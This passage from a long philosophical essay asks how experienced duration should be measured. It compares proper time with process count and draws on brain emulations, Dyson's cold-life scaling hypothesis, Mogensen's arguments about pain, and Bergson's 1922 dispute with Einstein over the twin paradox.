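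4. In one hour, an emulation with a speedup of 1,000 completes as many steps as an ordinary brain does in 1,000 hours.
5. Therefore, the emulation lives through 1,000 hours of experience in that hour.

No single source gives the argument in this form. Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe the emulation but not relativity, and Lewis describes personal time but not emulations. Toby used the ship to argue that slow minds are conscious, but drew no conclusion about how long a fast mind's experience lasts. *Draft Amnesty Week response to Mogenson on subjective time* defends subjective time but sets relativity aside, arguing that proper time is objective and that two minds in almost the same frame can still run at very different rates.

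The twin case establishes the first premise, given the ordinary assumption that experience depends on the brain. The fourth only describes the speedup. Bostrom and Shulman accept the third, since they hold that a mind can run on silicon as well as on neurons. Putting the emulation in a virtual world that runs at the same speedup also supports the third premise. A virtual mug would then fall at its normal pace. The emulation would count 70 virtual heartbeats to the virtual minute, just as Jill counts 70 on her ship, and neither could detect anything unusual from inside.

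The argument depends mainly on the second premise, because Jill's case fits equally well with the view that proper time determines experienced duration. Common vocabulary makes the difference easy to miss. The philosopher Salmon, writing on time travel, gives "clock", "process", "personal" and "subjective" as alternative names for a traveller's proper time. This is harmless for a human on a ship, but for an emulation on a desk those words no longer all refer to the same quantity.

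A defender of the second premise can point out that proper time alone doesn't determine how much a person lives through. If Jill's crew freezes her for the three-year outbound leg and thaws her unharmed at the turn, her watch advances three years, but she lives through none of them. However, this shows only that experience stops when the processes stop, not that the processes measure how long experience lasts. Similarly, a shop that stays shut all day has no opening hours and no sales, but we would not conclude that sales measure how long a shop is open.

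For a better test, suppose that cooling slows Jill's whole brain tenfold but leaves her conscious. She arrives at the turn with less than four months' worth of new thoughts and memories. On the process-count view, she has lived through less than four months. The physicist Freeman Dyson gave the same kind of answer for any creature that slows down as it cools. On the rival view, she has lived through three years of very slow experience.

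## Dyson's proposal that temperature sets experienced time

Dyson's *Time without end*, a set of lectures published in 1979, contains the clearest proposal by a physicist that experienced time is neither coordinate time nor proper time. Dyson wanted to know whether life could last forever in a universe that keeps expanding and cooling. Usable energy would become ever scarcer, so the survivors would have to live on less and less. He suggested they could do this by living more slowly, so he had to say how much a slow creature experiences.

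### A copy built for the cold

Life can adapt to the cold only if consciousness depends on how a brain is organised and not on the particular molecules in it. If the molecules matter, Dyson wrote, life will always need warmth and liquid water, and it will end when its galaxy runs out of fuel. He did not claim to know the answer, but as a "philosophical optimist" he assumed that consciousness depends on organisation. Life could then take other forms, such as a computer or a huge cloud of electrically charged dust grains.

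Dyson's biological scaling hypothesis compares a living creature with a copy of it, made quantum state by quantum state. In quantum mechanics, an operator called the Hamiltonian, H, fixes a system's energy levels and how fast its states change. The copy has the Hamiltonian

H_copy = λUHU⁻¹

Here λ is a positive number, and the operator U matches each state of the creature to a state of the copy. The copy may be made of something quite different. According to the hypothesis, if the copy's surroundings are at λ times the temperature of the creature's, the copy is alive and "subjectively identical to the original creature", and all its vital functions run at λ times the original speed.

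The physical part of this is plausible because of the Schrödinger equation, the basic law for how a quantum state ψ changes:

iħ dψ/dt = Hψ

If H shrinks to a hundredth of its value, so does the rate of change on the left, and the copy takes 100 times as long as the original to go through the same sequence of states. The temperature has to fall as well, because heat makes a system jump between states, and how often it does so depends on the ratio of the energy gaps to the temperature. If both shrink to a hundredth, heat disturbs the copy exactly as much as the original.

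### The formula for subjective time

From this hypothesis, Dyson concluded that the right measure of time as a creature experiences it is not physical time t but a quantity u, which he called subjective time:

u(t) = f ∫ θ(t′) dt′

The integral runs from a chosen starting point to the time t, θ is the creature's temperature in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero), and f is 1/(300 K·s). Dyson chose this value because people live at about 300 K and, by his rough estimate, a "moment of consciousness" lasts about a second. The formula therefore gives the number of moments. One moment takes 1 second at 300 K and 100 seconds at 3 K, close to the present temperature of the radiation that fills space.

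In their critique of Dyson's plan, *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, Krauss and Starkman explain that "physical time" here means proper time. The formula is then a special case of the process count N = ∫ r dτ, in which temperature sets the process rate, r = fθ. A copy of Jill built to live at 500 K would therefore have as many moments in her six years as Jack has in his ten at 300 K.

In *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe*, Freese and Kinney interpret u as the number of computations a creature could perform, where a computation is any change of state in a quantum system. By the uncertainty principle, such a change takes at least about ħ/kT, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At 300 K this is about 25 femtoseconds, so roughly 40 trillion changes could fit into one of Dyson's moments.

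The formula does not apply directly to an emulation running on a computer chip, because the value of f comes from human beings and carries over only to scaled copies of them, and a chip running a program is not a scaled copy of a brain. A chip is only slightly warmer than a brain, so putting its temperature into the formula would give the emulation about one moment per second, whatever its speedup. A true scaled copy that ran 1,000 times faster would have to live at 300,000 K, about 50 times the temperature of the Sun's surface. Defenders of the process-count view can still use Dyson's underlying principle that the same sequence of states contains the same amount of experience however long it takes.

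### What the hypothesis adds to physics

Dyson described the hypothesis as purely theoretical and said that no experiment could test it at present. He also warned against applying it to a single animal that cools down. When a snake or lizard gets colder, its metabolism slows exponentially, not in proportion to its temperature. The hypothesis describes a collection of copies of the snake, each adapted to its own temperature. It therefore applies at 30 K only to a version of Jill whose every part has been rebuilt to work at that temperature, since the original Jill would be frozen solid.

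The integral adds up moments over a life in which the temperature keeps falling, whereas the hypothesis compares separate creatures at fixed temperatures. To use both, we have to assume that life keeps rebuilding itself for colder conditions and that the moments of the successive versions add up to a single span of experience.

The more important addition is the phrase "subjectively identical". Quantum mechanics supports the claim that the copy passes through matching states at a hundredth of the speed, but it includes no claims about experience. Someone who measures experience by proper time could accept all the physics and still hold that a headache lasts 100 times as long for the copy at 3 K. Asking the copy would not settle the question, because it would describe the headache in the same words as the original.

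Relativity does not supply the missing step either. Dyson's formula agrees with the second premise of the argument from relativity, that a traveller's own processes determine how much the traveller lives through, but he did not infer the formula from time dilation. His copy could run slow while sitting still next to an ordinary atomic clock that kept its usual rate. Dyson's proposal is therefore a good precedent for taking process-based time seriously in physics, but it is not evidence that relativity leads to process-based time, because he had to add a hypothesis about life.

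### Unlimited experience on limited energy

Dyson's reason for wanting cold creatures was that they are thrifty. He estimated that a person gives off about 200 watts at 300 K, which is 200 joules for each one-second moment. The waste heat from one moment is proportional to temperature, because a given amount of disorder costs less energy to get rid of in the cold. The number of moments per second is also proportional to temperature. Power therefore falls as the square of the temperature:

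m = kfQθ²

Here m is the power and Q is the disorder the creature creates per moment, which measures its complexity. For a human, Q is about 10²³ bits. The table compares a person with a copy of that person at 3 K.

| | 300 K | 3 K |
|---|---|---|
| Length of one moment | 1 second | 100 seconds |
| Energy per moment | 200 joules | 2 joules |
| Power | 200 watts | 0.02 watts |
| Moments in a year | 31.6 million | 316,000 |
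| Moments from a million joules | 5,000 | 500,000 |

The cold copy experiences fewer moments in a year but 100 times as many from the same store of energy. If life kept cooling at a suitable rate, it seemed that a finite store of energy might provide an unlimited number of moments.

Dyson found that this does not work as it stands, because a creature must also get rid of its waste heat. He showed that the maximum power a body can radiate falls as the cube of its temperature. Halving the temperature cuts the heat produced to a quarter but the heat that can escape to an eighth. Below some temperature, the creature would produce heat faster than it could lose it. It could not cool any further, so its power consumption would stop falling and its energy store would eventually run out.

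His solution was hibernation. The creature sleeps for part of the time, with its metabolism practically stopped, while its radiator goes on shedding heat. If the fraction of time it spends awake also falls in proportion to its temperature, its average heat production falls as the cube and stays within the limit. Let the temperature fall with time as t⁻ᵖ. The totals for subjective time and energy are then

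u ∝ ∫ t⁻²ᵖ dt and E ∝ ∫ t⁻³ᵖ dt

As t grows, total subjective time increases without limit if p is at most 1/2, and total energy use stays finite if p is more than 1/3. Dyson picked p = 3/8, which meets both conditions. Subjective time then grows as the fourth root of t, so the universe must become 16 times as old for subjective time to double. By his calculation, a society as complex as present-day humanity could survive forever on the energy the Sun radiates in eight hours.

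Krauss and Starkman accepted the scaling hypothesis for the sake of argument but denied that it allows endless life. By the time they wrote, astronomers had found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. If the cause is a cosmological constant, meaning a fixed energy density of empty space, the universe will never cool below a certain temperature. Creatures that cannot get colder than this need a minimum amount of energy per moment, so a finite store gives them a finite number of moments. Krauss and Starkman also argued that hibernation would fail in any ever-expanding universe, because the sleepers need an alarm clock and every alarm clock eventually breaks. Finally, a finite system has only finitely many states, so it would eventually have to repeat itself.

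Freese and Kinney disputed part of this, calculating that if the energy driving the acceleration thins out fast enough, the minimum temperature keeps falling and Dyson's plan can still work, though each individual's memory would be finite. According to *The Beginning and the End* (2013), Dyson acknowledged in 2004 that his plan fails if the acceleration continues. Whether it will continue is uncertain, because results from the large galaxy survey DESI hint that dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, is weakening.

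The dispute is about how much subjective time is possible in the universe. Both sides calculate it with Dyson's formula, so we can't learn from either result whether the formula measures experience correctly.

### Infinitely many events in a finite time

A process count can also be infinite when proper time is finite. Dyson considered whether this could happen in a universe that stops expanding and collapses. As the end approached, the surroundings would heat up and creatures could live faster and faster. But if they stayed near the temperature of the background radiation, they would have only a finite number of moments left and would need infinite energy to live through them. They would still need infinite energy if they ran hotter. He concluded that biological clocks could never speed up enough to fit infinite subjective time into such a universe.

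Charles Misner, an American physicist, had made a similar point about the past in 1969. General relativity implies that the universe began a finite proper time ago. Misner proposed describing its early history with a different time parameter, based on the logarithm of its size, so that each halving of the size counts as an equal step back. In the early universe, when radiation dominated, each halving takes us back to a quarter of the age, from 1 second to 1/4 second, then to 1/16, and so on. There are infinitely many such steps, and none reaches zero. *Cosmology and the Origin of the Universe* (2017) compares such a beginning to absolute zero, a temperature that can be approached but never reached.

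Misner preferred this parameter for a physical reason. In a model he had studied, the early universe expands along some directions while it contracts along another, and the directions keep changing roles. These changes never stop as the model is traced back towards the beginning. *Gravitation and cosmology with York time* (2016) quotes his conclusion that the universe is "meaningfully infinitely old" because "infinitely many things have happened since the beginning".

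Misner did not give up proper time, however. In their textbook, he, Kip Thorne and John Wheeler call it the "most physical real time we know" (quoted in Rugh and Zinkernagel 2016, *Limits of time in cosmology*). They also suggest judging whether the universe has a finite age by counting the ticks of clocks that could actually exist. Rugh and Zinkernagel doubt that such clocks could exist in the earliest universe. They argue that known physics offers no process with a definite duration that could serve as a clock before about a hundred-billionth of a second after the Big Bang.

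The count also depends on which process is counted. Wetterich (2024), in *Physical time for the beginning universe*, proposes defining physical time by the number of oscillations of a wave. In common models of the early universe, light waves have oscillated infinitely many times since the beginning, so by that count the universe has always existed. For some particles with mass, the number is finite. Neither Misner nor Wetterich was writing about experience, and no one existed at the beginning to experience anything, so infinitely many events then do not amount to an infinitely long experience.

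The physicist Frank Tipler did apply the idea to experience. In his theory, the universe collapses to a final state called the Omega Point, and intelligent life steers the collapse. Tipler (2007), in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*, argues that light would travel around the universe infinitely many times before the end. If each circuit counts as one tick of a clock, an infinite amount of time remains, even though the proper time is finite. Tipler thinks the number of experiences life will have, which he calls "experiential time", is a still better measure. He avoids Dyson's energy problem by arguing that the collapse would supply unlimited energy.

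Physicists and philosophers have widely rejected this cosmology. *Colonising the Galaxies*, a philosophical critique, finds no reason to believe it and quotes the cosmologist George Ellis, who called Tipler's book on the subject "a masterpiece of pseudoscience". Tipler accepts that the theory is false if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating forever, but he predicts that our descendants will stop the acceleration by annihilating matter. Collapse is not ruled out, and *Principle of no paradoxical Universe* (2026) lists it among three possible futures if dark energy is changing. But collapse alone would not prove Tipler right, because his theory also requires life to spread through the whole universe and control how it ends.

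Even if all of that happened, general relativity would give only a finite proper time and an infinite number of light circuits. Tipler makes a further choice in preferring experiential time near the end. Someone who measures experience by proper time would say that those last creatures had infinitely many experiences in a finite life.

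## The case for measuring experience by proper time

Most people take for granted that a headache lasts as long as the clock in the room shows, however much the sufferer thinks about in the meantime. By the same reasoning, Tipler's last creatures would have infinitely many experiences in a finite life. Relativity requires one change to this view. Clocks that move differently record different durations, so we have to say which clock we mean.

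### A repair to clock time

Suppose Jill has a headache on her outbound leg that lasts an hour by her watch. It lasts 1 hour 40 minutes in Earth's frame, and about 4 hours 33 minutes in the frame of her ship on the way home. It would be absurd to call the headache worse in one frame than in another. Mogensen's proper-time measure avoids this because it gives one hour in every frame. If Jack and Jill both have toothache from the moment they part until they meet again, by this measure his lasts ten years and hers six.

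The repaired view depends only on when Jill is in pain and how much it hurts. Her thoughts don't count, and neither does dreamless sleep, when she feels nothing. But process count, like proper time, is the same in every frame, so the repair isn't yet a reason to prefer proper time to process count.

Proper time has an advantage in comparisons between minds. An hour of it is the same quantity for a person, a mouse and an emulation, whereas a process count needs a unit that different kinds of mind may not share. Mogensen raises this problem for the volume of conscious thought. Comparing very different minds might be like asking whether more charge has flowed through a wire than water through a pipe.

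Measuring experience by proper time also fits the simplest account of why longer pains are worse, which is that they contain more painful moments to add up. Some psychologists and economists measure well-being this way, by asking people at intervals how they feel and adding up the answers over clock time. In the draft paper *Subjective Duration* (2013), the philosopher Geoffrey Lee calls this the naive view and grants that it has a strong intuitive pull, but argues that most people would give it up on reflection.

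In Lee's example, you choose between two hour-long sessions of pain, with the pain equally intense at every moment of both. Just before one session, all the processing in your brain will double in speed, so that the hour will be subjectively just like two ordinary hours of the same pain. Lee thinks the common-sense choice is the session without the speedup. A defender of proper time has to say that the two sessions are equally bad.

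### Does it matter how long a pain feels?

Mogensen's work offers the best support for that answer, although its conclusion is narrower than a defence of proper time. Mogensen argues against the claim that, of two pains with the same intensity and objective duration, the one that feels longer is worse. Mogensen asks what feeling longer could consist in, and then whether we would care about that thing if we had not been told it was felt duration.

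One theory is that people's thoughts race in an emergency, so events seem slow in comparison. This would explain why a student whose steering failed at 60 miles per hour reported that the few seconds before the car stopped seemed like five minutes. Mogensen finds it hard to see why a pain should be worse merely because memories and imaginings pass more quickly alongside it. Racing thoughts might well make a pain more intense, for instance by drawing attention to it, but then the pain is worse because of its intensity, which Lee's example holds fixed.

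The other theory is that experience comes in separate frames, like those of a film, and that time feels slower when there are more frames per second. Mogensen looks for a reason why more frames should make a pain worse and finds only one that would apply to every pain. Perhaps each frame is a short burst of pain, followed by a gap too brief to notice. If the bursts stay the same length, having more of them per second leaves less time free of pain.

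This would limit how much difference a speedup could make. If each burst lasts x milliseconds and each gap y, closing all the gaps multiplies the pain by

1 + y/x

With bursts of 10 milliseconds and gaps of 30, the pain could become at most four times as bad. For a speedup of 1,000 to make it 1,000 times as bad, the bursts would have to fill only a thousandth of an ordinary hour of pain. The extra frames would be bad because they filled more of the hour, so this explanation still measures pain by clock time, with a more careful estimate of how much of that time is painful.

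The writer Michael St. Jules pointed out a way round the limit in comments on Mogensen's *Why I’m skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, an online summary of the argument. If the frames had no duration, their lengths would add up to zero, so we would have to count the frames instead, and twice as many would mean twice as much pain. Mogensen called this an interesting objection that needed more thought, and compared such frames to events that have probability zero but can still happen. Many philosophers doubt that a pain without duration makes sense.

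Jason Schukraft, whose research on animals inspired Mogensen's paper, argued by analogy with intensity that experience should be measured by felt duration. Two people may receive the same electric shock and suffer differently, and what matters is how bad the shock feels to each of them. Mogensen answers with the example of touching a hot stove. The length of the burning sensation matters in itself, rather than the length of the contact. How long the sensation lasts is already a fact about your experience, and a clock can measure it.

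None of this proves that proper time is the right measure, as Mogensen acknowledges in the 2023 working paper. He offers no positive argument there for measuring pain by objective duration, though he finds the view more plausible than it first appears. He also gives some credence to the idea that neither kind of duration matters in itself. Longer pains might be worse because of some deeper property that normally accompanies duration but has nothing essentially to do with time. In the online summary, he estimates a 10–30% chance that animals differ in their rate of experience in a morally relevant way, compared with Schukraft's 70%, and adds that his estimate is not very stable.

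Mogensen's doubt also differs from Lee's. Lee denies that a long experience has any felt length beyond how long it later seems to have lasted. Mogensen allows that it may have one, built up from the felt lengths of its short parts, and doubts only that this length matters.

### Simone's copies

Many people find a thought experiment about simulated lives more persuasive than any theory of felt duration. Mogensen imagines a woman, Simone, whose nervous system contains tiny probes that record all its activity from birth. After her death, people use the recordings to simulate her whole life on a computer several times. Some runs take less than an hour and others take decades. If the simulations are conscious, each copy has all of Simone's experiences and cannot tell how fast the computer is running. Every copy's life therefore seems to contain as much pleasure and pain as Simone's did, which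 would make clock time irrelevant.

Mogensen questions the claim that the lives are indistinguishable. To compare two lives moment by moment, we must decide which moment of one goes with which moment of the other. We could place a clock beside each subject, start each clock at that subject's first experience, and pair the moments at which the clocks show the same proper time. Suppose Simone lived for 80 years and one of the runs takes an hour. When both clocks show half an hour, the copy is having the experiences of a 40-year-old and Simone is a newborn, so the lives are very easy to tell apart when paired this way.

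Alternatively, we could pair Simone's fortieth birthday with the copy's fortieth birthday, and do the same for every other experience. The experiences in each pair would then be the same, but we would have matched 40 years of proper time with 30 minutes. Mogensen admits that pairing by clocks assumes that objective duration is what matters. Pairing by experience makes the same kind of assumption in favour of subjective duration, so the copies cannot settle the dispute.

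A defender of subjective time might try to stay neutral by requiring only that the moments of two experiences can be paired so that nobody could tell the paired moments apart. Mogensen replies with an example of two very simple minds. The first comes into existence, feels a constant pain for one second, and vanishes. It remembers only the last few milliseconds. The second is just like it, except that its pain lasts two seconds. If we pair each time t in the short pain with the time 2t in the long one, every moment has a partner that feels exactly the same. Yet the two-second pain is surely worse, because it is just as bad at every moment and lasts twice as long.

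The example refutes this argument for subjective time, but it doesn't support proper time over process count. If the two minds run at the same rate, the longer pain also contains twice as many steps, so it is twice as bad by both measures. To make the measures disagree, we would have to run the one-second mind at double speed. It would then go through as many steps as the two-second mind, and it is much less obvious which pain would be worse.

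A pain that consisted of a single unchanging state would be a better test. Its process count would be zero however long it lasted, so only proper time could explain why two seconds of it would be worse than one. *The subject in subjective time*, the thesis that defends the process-based view, lists unchanging states among its unsolved problems. But such a pain may be impossible. In *Complex experience, relativity and abandoning simultaneity*, Power (2010) argues from special relativity that experience is dynamic and extends over time, and that static experience is implausible.

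Another argument for treating all of Simone's copies alike is that every run carries out the same computation. In the standard mathematical model of a computer, the Turing machine, a computation is a sequence of states with no specified durations. If a mind is only such a computation, its speed should make no difference to its experience. Mogensen replies that the lack of timing is a known gap in the model. Even defenders of computational theories of mind add assumptions about how long each operation takes in the brain. Proper time is a property of each physical run rather than of the program, and we can't assume that experience depends only on the program.

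A commenter on *Why I’m skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights* observed that lowering a processor's clock speed lengthens the pauses between bursts of signals but does not slow the signals themselves. The commenter suggested that these pauses matter no more than periods of unconsciousness.

If that is right, the two measures give the same result for some speedups. If each step involves a fifth of a nanosecond of activity at any clock speed, a fast run and a slow run of Simone's life contain the same number of steps and the same total time of activity. Someone who counts only the proper time in which a mind feels something would find equal amounts of experience in both. The measures would still differ for hardware that shortened the activity in each step.

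### A reply from the other side

*The subject in subjective time* accepts Mogensen's point that proper time gives a pain an objective duration. It then asks whether proper time might itself be a kind of subjective time, because it is time from the traveller's own perspective even though it has a single correct value.

The thesis answers that "perspective" has two meanings here. Subjective time depends on how a mind measures what it is going through. Proper time depends on the path the mind takes through spacetime, whether or not it measures anything. Jill's six years are her own in the second sense, and a stone in her luggage would also have a proper time of six years. This is a good reason to resist the argument from relativity.

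The thesis still prefers subjective time as a measure of well-being, and relies on an example from the cartoon *Rick and Morty*. Imagine that somebody lifts a headset off you in an arcade, and you remember that your whole life so far was a game that took a few minutes. The machine ran your brain faster, so you really had all those experiences. The author cannot accept that your joys and sufferings counted for only a few minutes, and would not exchange one second of agony for half a second of the same agony that felt like a million years.

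Anyone who measures pain strictly by proper time has to recommend that exchange. This is the view's hardest consequence to accept, and Mogensen admits that the contrary intuition is difficult to give up. The defender's best reply is that we can't imagine the half second accurately. We picture a million years of dread, exhaustion and despair, which would normally make each moment worse, but in the example no moment of the half second hurts more than any moment of the full second.

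The thesis also argues that clock time is an odd way to measure anything a brain does. Suppose a brain processes a certain number of hormone molecules in an hour. If we slow the whole brain to half speed, it processes the same molecules in two hours. Snapshots taken at regular intervals would show the molecules twice as often, but we would not say that the brain had processed twice as much hormone. On this argument, there is likewise no reason to say that a slowed brain has twice as much pain.

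Whether to measure pain by process count or by adding up its level over time depends on whether pain is more like the amount of a hormone processed or the amount present. Doctors measure a patient's total exposure to a drug by adding up its concentration in the blood over clock time, so a drug that stays at the same level for twice as long gives twice the exposure. The hormone example shows that process count is a reasonable way to measure some things in a brain, but we would need a further argument that pain is one of them.

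According to the thesis, Mogensen's main concern about its positive theory was who the sufferer is. The theory identifies the subject with the stream of thought, but we could just as well identify ourselves with our feelings. If we did, the pain would be part of the subject, with no separate stream of thought to measure it against.

### When and where an experience happens

Two arguments from the philosophy of mind connect experience more closely to the clock beside it. The first uses the principle that every experience occupies the same interval of time as its physical correlate, the brain activity that goes with it. Lee endorsed this principle in 2014, and Builes and Impagnatiello call it the Temporal Identity Principle in *Experience and Time*. If the experience is that brain activity, the two must start and stop together. The same seems to hold if the activity makes up the experience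 the way people's activities make up a party, because a party lasts exactly as long as those activities do.

Builes and Impagnatiello think the most plausible way to reject the principle is to accept dualism, the view that experiences are something in addition to brain activity. If brain activity causes an experience, the experience might come at the end of the activity or just after it.

When the upload reads a newspaper while a mug falls, the processing takes 0.4 seconds by a clock beside the computer. By this principle, the experience must also begin and end within those 0.4 seconds, so it cannot literally extend over the six and a half minutes that a human reader would need. If the upload has six and a half minutes of experience, "six and a half minutes" must refer to the amount of experience and not to the interval it occupies.

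Supporters of process count can accept this. The upload's 0.4 seconds may hold much more experience than 0.4 seconds of a person's life, just as two pipes of the same length may hold different amounts of water. The principle gives the length of an experience in seconds, but it does not imply that, at a given intensity, the amount of experience is proportional to that length. A defender of proper time must add that assumption to get an amount.

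The second argument uses relativity to show that experiences have a place. In *Qualia share their correlates' locations*, Sinhababu (2023) starts from the premise that if something happens at the same time as a physical event in every reference frame, it also happens in the same place. The
second premise is that the elements of experience happen at the same time as their correlates in every frame. It follows that they are where their correlates are, inside the brain. Bertrand Russell suggested something similar in 1927 but did not pursue it.

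Sinhababu illustrates the argument with a woman in Chicago who looks up at a blue sky. Suppose that her experience of blue were in Washington, DC, but simultaneous with her brain activity in the ground frame. When two events are simultaneous in the ground frame, the one farther ahead happens earlier in the frame of a train traveling from Chicago to Washington. In the train's frame, her experience would therefore come before the brain activity that produces it, by about 4 milliseconds at 0.8 of the speed of light. Placing the experience in her head avoids this problem in every frame.

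The evidence for the second premise is indirect. When we open our eyes to a clear sky, we notice no delay before we see blue, and the causes scientists observe elsewhere do not skip over time before taking effect. A delay too short to detect remains possible. Sinhababu also counts two things as sharing a time if one comes immediately after the other, so the argument does not determine the exact length of an experience.

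It does support the proper-time view's assumption that a pain has a location. Proper time is measured along a worldline, and a pain with no location would have no worldline. If the pain is in Jill's head, the right clock is one that travels with her head. For an emulation, it is one beside the computer. As with Lee's principle, this establishes when and where the emulation's experience happens, but not how much of it there is.

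### Minds with many worldlines

Each part of a brain follows a slightly different worldline, though we have so far treated each mind as having only one. If the top of a person's brain is 10 centimetres above the base and the person stands upright for 80 years, the top ages about 28 nanoseconds more than the base. That is far too little to make a difference to how long a pain lasts.

An emulation could be much more spread out. Suppose it runs on two servers, one a kilometre higher than the other. The upper server's clock gains about 3.4 microseconds a year on the lower one. If the emulation is in pain for a year by the lower clock, which clock gives the duration of the pain?

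*The subject in subjective time* raises a version of this problem but leaves it to others to solve. According to the extended mind hypothesis, a notebook or phone that someone constantly relies on can be part of that person's mind, which raises the question of where the experiencer would then be.

Sinhababu suggests a partial answer, which is that different elements of experience may have different correlates. If all the activity that goes with the pain is in the lower server, the lower clock measures the pain's duration, whatever the upper server is doing. But if the pain depends on activity in both servers at once, it has no single worldline and therefore no single proper time. We could use the lower clock, the upper clock or an average, and relativity gives no reason to prefer any of them.

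The choice hardly matters in practice, because the clocks differ by about one part in ten trillion and nobody can say to the microsecond when an ordinary headache begins or ends. A pain can still be worse for lasting longer, even if its length is slightly vague.

The choice would matter if half of the emulation ran on a computer at the centre of a ring while the other half travelled round the ring at 0.8 of the speed of light, with signals passing constantly between them. While the central clock recorded ten hours, the moving one would record six. In a ring small enough for quick signals, the acceleration would destroy any real hardware, but the idea is not contradictory. If the whole system were in pain throughout, proper time would give two lengths for the pain, six hours and ten. The number of signals exchanged is the same for every observer, so process count would give a single answer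 once we had chosen the signals as the steps to count.

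## Bergson's view that lived time is not a clock reading

Proper time and process count both give the length of an experience as a number. The French philosopher Henri Bergson denied that any number could do this. He was already internationally famous, largely for his work on time, when he tried in 1922 to show that relativity was compatible with his view.

### Duration as a melody

Bergson (1922), in *Durée et simultanéité* (*Duration and Simultaneity*), compares lived time to a melody that we hear with our eyes closed, thinking of nothing else. Each note continues the ones before it, so we hear a single movement rather than separate sounds. Bergson calls this continuity *durée*, or duration. He argues that it requires at least a trace of memory, because without something to carry one moment into the next there would be only a single instant, with no before or after. He concludes that we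 cannot conceive of something lasting without bringing in some consciousness.

Bergson argued that lived duration has no measurable length. This distinguishes it from felt duration, which is supposed to be a length even if we struggle to find it. To measure a table, we lay a ruler along it, but we can't lay this minute along the last one, because the last one has gone. We measure something in space instead. If you run a finger across a sheet of paper with your eyes shut, you feel one undivided movement. When you open your eyes, you see the line your finger traced. You can divide and measure that line, and you then say you have measured the time of the movement.

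According to Bergson, we measure time with a clock by noticing that one event coincides with one position of the hand and a later event with another, and counting the positions in between. We are therefore counting simultaneities, and the count leaves out whatever happens between them. Thompson, in *Clock time contra lived time*, contrasts this with other measurements. The platinum bar that once defined the metre had a length itself, but a pendulum occupies only one position at a time and retains nothing of the earlier ones. Only someone who remembers those positions can recognise them as a succession.

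### The exchange with Einstein

On 6 April 1922, Bergson and Einstein met at the Société française de philosophie in Paris to discuss relativity. Bergson's book was already in press. Canales (2005) writes in *Einstein, Bergson, and the Experiment that Failed* that Bergson said he had come to listen. Vinck adds in *Revisiting the Einstein-Bergson debate* that his peers and students pressed him to speak.

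Craig (2016) notes in *Bergson Was Right about Relativity (well, partly)!* that Bergson used the occasion to defend absolute simultaneity, leaving aside the twins and his misunderstanding of special relativity. Einstein had defined the simultaneity of distant events using synchronised clocks, which makes it depend on the frame. But Bergson said that we directly perceive an event and the reading on the clock beside it as occurring together, and that otherwise we could not use clocks and nobody would buy them.

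He then imagined intelligent microbes, to whom the gap between the event and the clock would seem enormous. They would insist on synchronising tiny clocks of their own and tell Einstein, "we are more Einsteinian than you". The microbes would be right, but the effect is far too small for anyone to perceive. Frames moving relative to each other at 0.8 of the speed of light differ by only about 4 nanoseconds on the timing of events a metre apart. Bergson did not object to relativity as physics, but he wanted to establish that philosophers still had to work out what its concepts meant.

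Thompson reports that Einstein took only a minute to reply. Einstein said the philosopher's time would have to be both psychological and physical. We perceive some things as simultaneous, he argued, but events happen independently of us, and because light takes time to reach us, we cannot determine from perception alone which events are simultaneous. He concluded that the philosopher's time does not exist and that "there is only a psychological time different from that of the physicist", in the translation Vinck quotes. The psychologist Henri Piéron supported him, saying astronomers had long known that they could not base precise timings on what observers perceive as simultaneous.

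Einstein's reply separated psychological time from the physicist's time but gave no rule for converting one into the other, so it does not help anyone who wants to derive a measure of experience from relativity.

### Peter, Paul and the cannonball

Bergson's treatment of the twins appeared later that year, in the book. It starts from Langevin's story of a traveller in a projectile whose speed falls short of light's by one part in 20,000. The traveller ages two years while Earth ages 200. Bergson calls the traveller Paul and the man who stays at home Peter. He accepts the calculation as physics but denies that Paul lives through only two years. His argument has five steps:

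1. Peter lives through 200 years between Paul's departure and return.
2. To learn how much Paul lives through, we must ask the conscious Paul, not Peter's picture of him.
3. The conscious Paul takes his projectile to be at rest, so for him it is Earth that flies away and comes back.
4. Motion is reciprocal, so everything we said about Peter now applies to Paul.
5. Therefore, Paul also lives through 200 years.

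On this account, neither man lives through the two years, which Peter ascribes to Paul so that the laws of physics keep the same form in Peter's description. Bergson compares Peter to a painter who rightly draws a distant man as a dwarf, even though the man has not shrunk.

The conclusion mattered to Bergson because he favoured a single time for the whole universe. He assumed that all human minds live at the same pace, and he imagined them spread across space, with each mind's experience overlapping its neighbour's at the edge. Their common pace would then join everything into one duration. If Peter lived through 200 years and Paul through two, they would not share a pace, and their experiences could not be joined in this way.

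### Why the journeys are not interchangeable

Bergson was right to consider Paul's point of view, and right that Paul can take his projectile to be at rest while it coasts. He was wrong to treat the two journeys as interchangeable. The distance between the men grows and shrinks in the same way from either man's point of view, but only Paul's worldline bends, because only he turns round. Bergson's description would be accurate only if Paul coasted throughout while Earth turned round, and then Peter would be younger at the reunion.

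The comparison with the painter fails at the same point. The distant man looks full size again when he walks back, but Paul's clock still shows two years when it returns, while Peter's shows 200. Atomic clocks flown round the world have come back showing different times from those on the ground.

A physicist put the problem to Bergson in a letter, which Bergson printed without the writer's name in the second edition of *Duration and Simultaneity* (1923). Suppose Paul flies from Earth past a row of clocks synchronised with Peter's, at a speed that halves his own clock's rate in Earth's frame. When Paul's clock shows 1 hour, the clock he is passing shows 2. When he turns back, his clock shows 2 hours and the one beside it shows 4. When he reaches Earth, his shows 4 and Peter's shows 8. Each comparison is between two clocks side by side, and Bergson had argued in Paris that this kind of simultaneity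 is absolute.

Bergson replied that the travelling Paul cannot read anything, because he is only an image in Peter's mind, and that the conscious Paul would live through 8 hours. He even claimed that the returning clock lags at the instant it touches Earth, when it is still moving, but shows the same time as Peter's as soon as it rejoins Peter's system.

In the second edition, Bergson also argues that acceleration is reciprocal. When a train brakes suddenly, its passengers feel a jolt and people beside the track do not, which seems to show who has really changed speed. Bergson answers that a jolted body is many small systems moving in different ways, and that anyone who thinks in terms of relativity must translate what they feel into what they could see. This is strange advice from a philosopher of lived experience. Vinck points out that a change of motion needs a cause, such as an engine,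 and that only Paul feels its push. The turn is therefore part of Paul's lived duration and not of Peter's, so even by Bergson's own standard the two men are not interchangeable.

The argument also conflicts with Bergson's own theory. He held that nobody can measure lived duration, yet he said that Peter's inner life lasted 200 years, a figure he could only have taken from a clock or calendar. He then assigned the same length to Paul's inner life. He could instead have accepted that the two clocks showed different times and asked separately what each man had lived through.

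### Replies and defences

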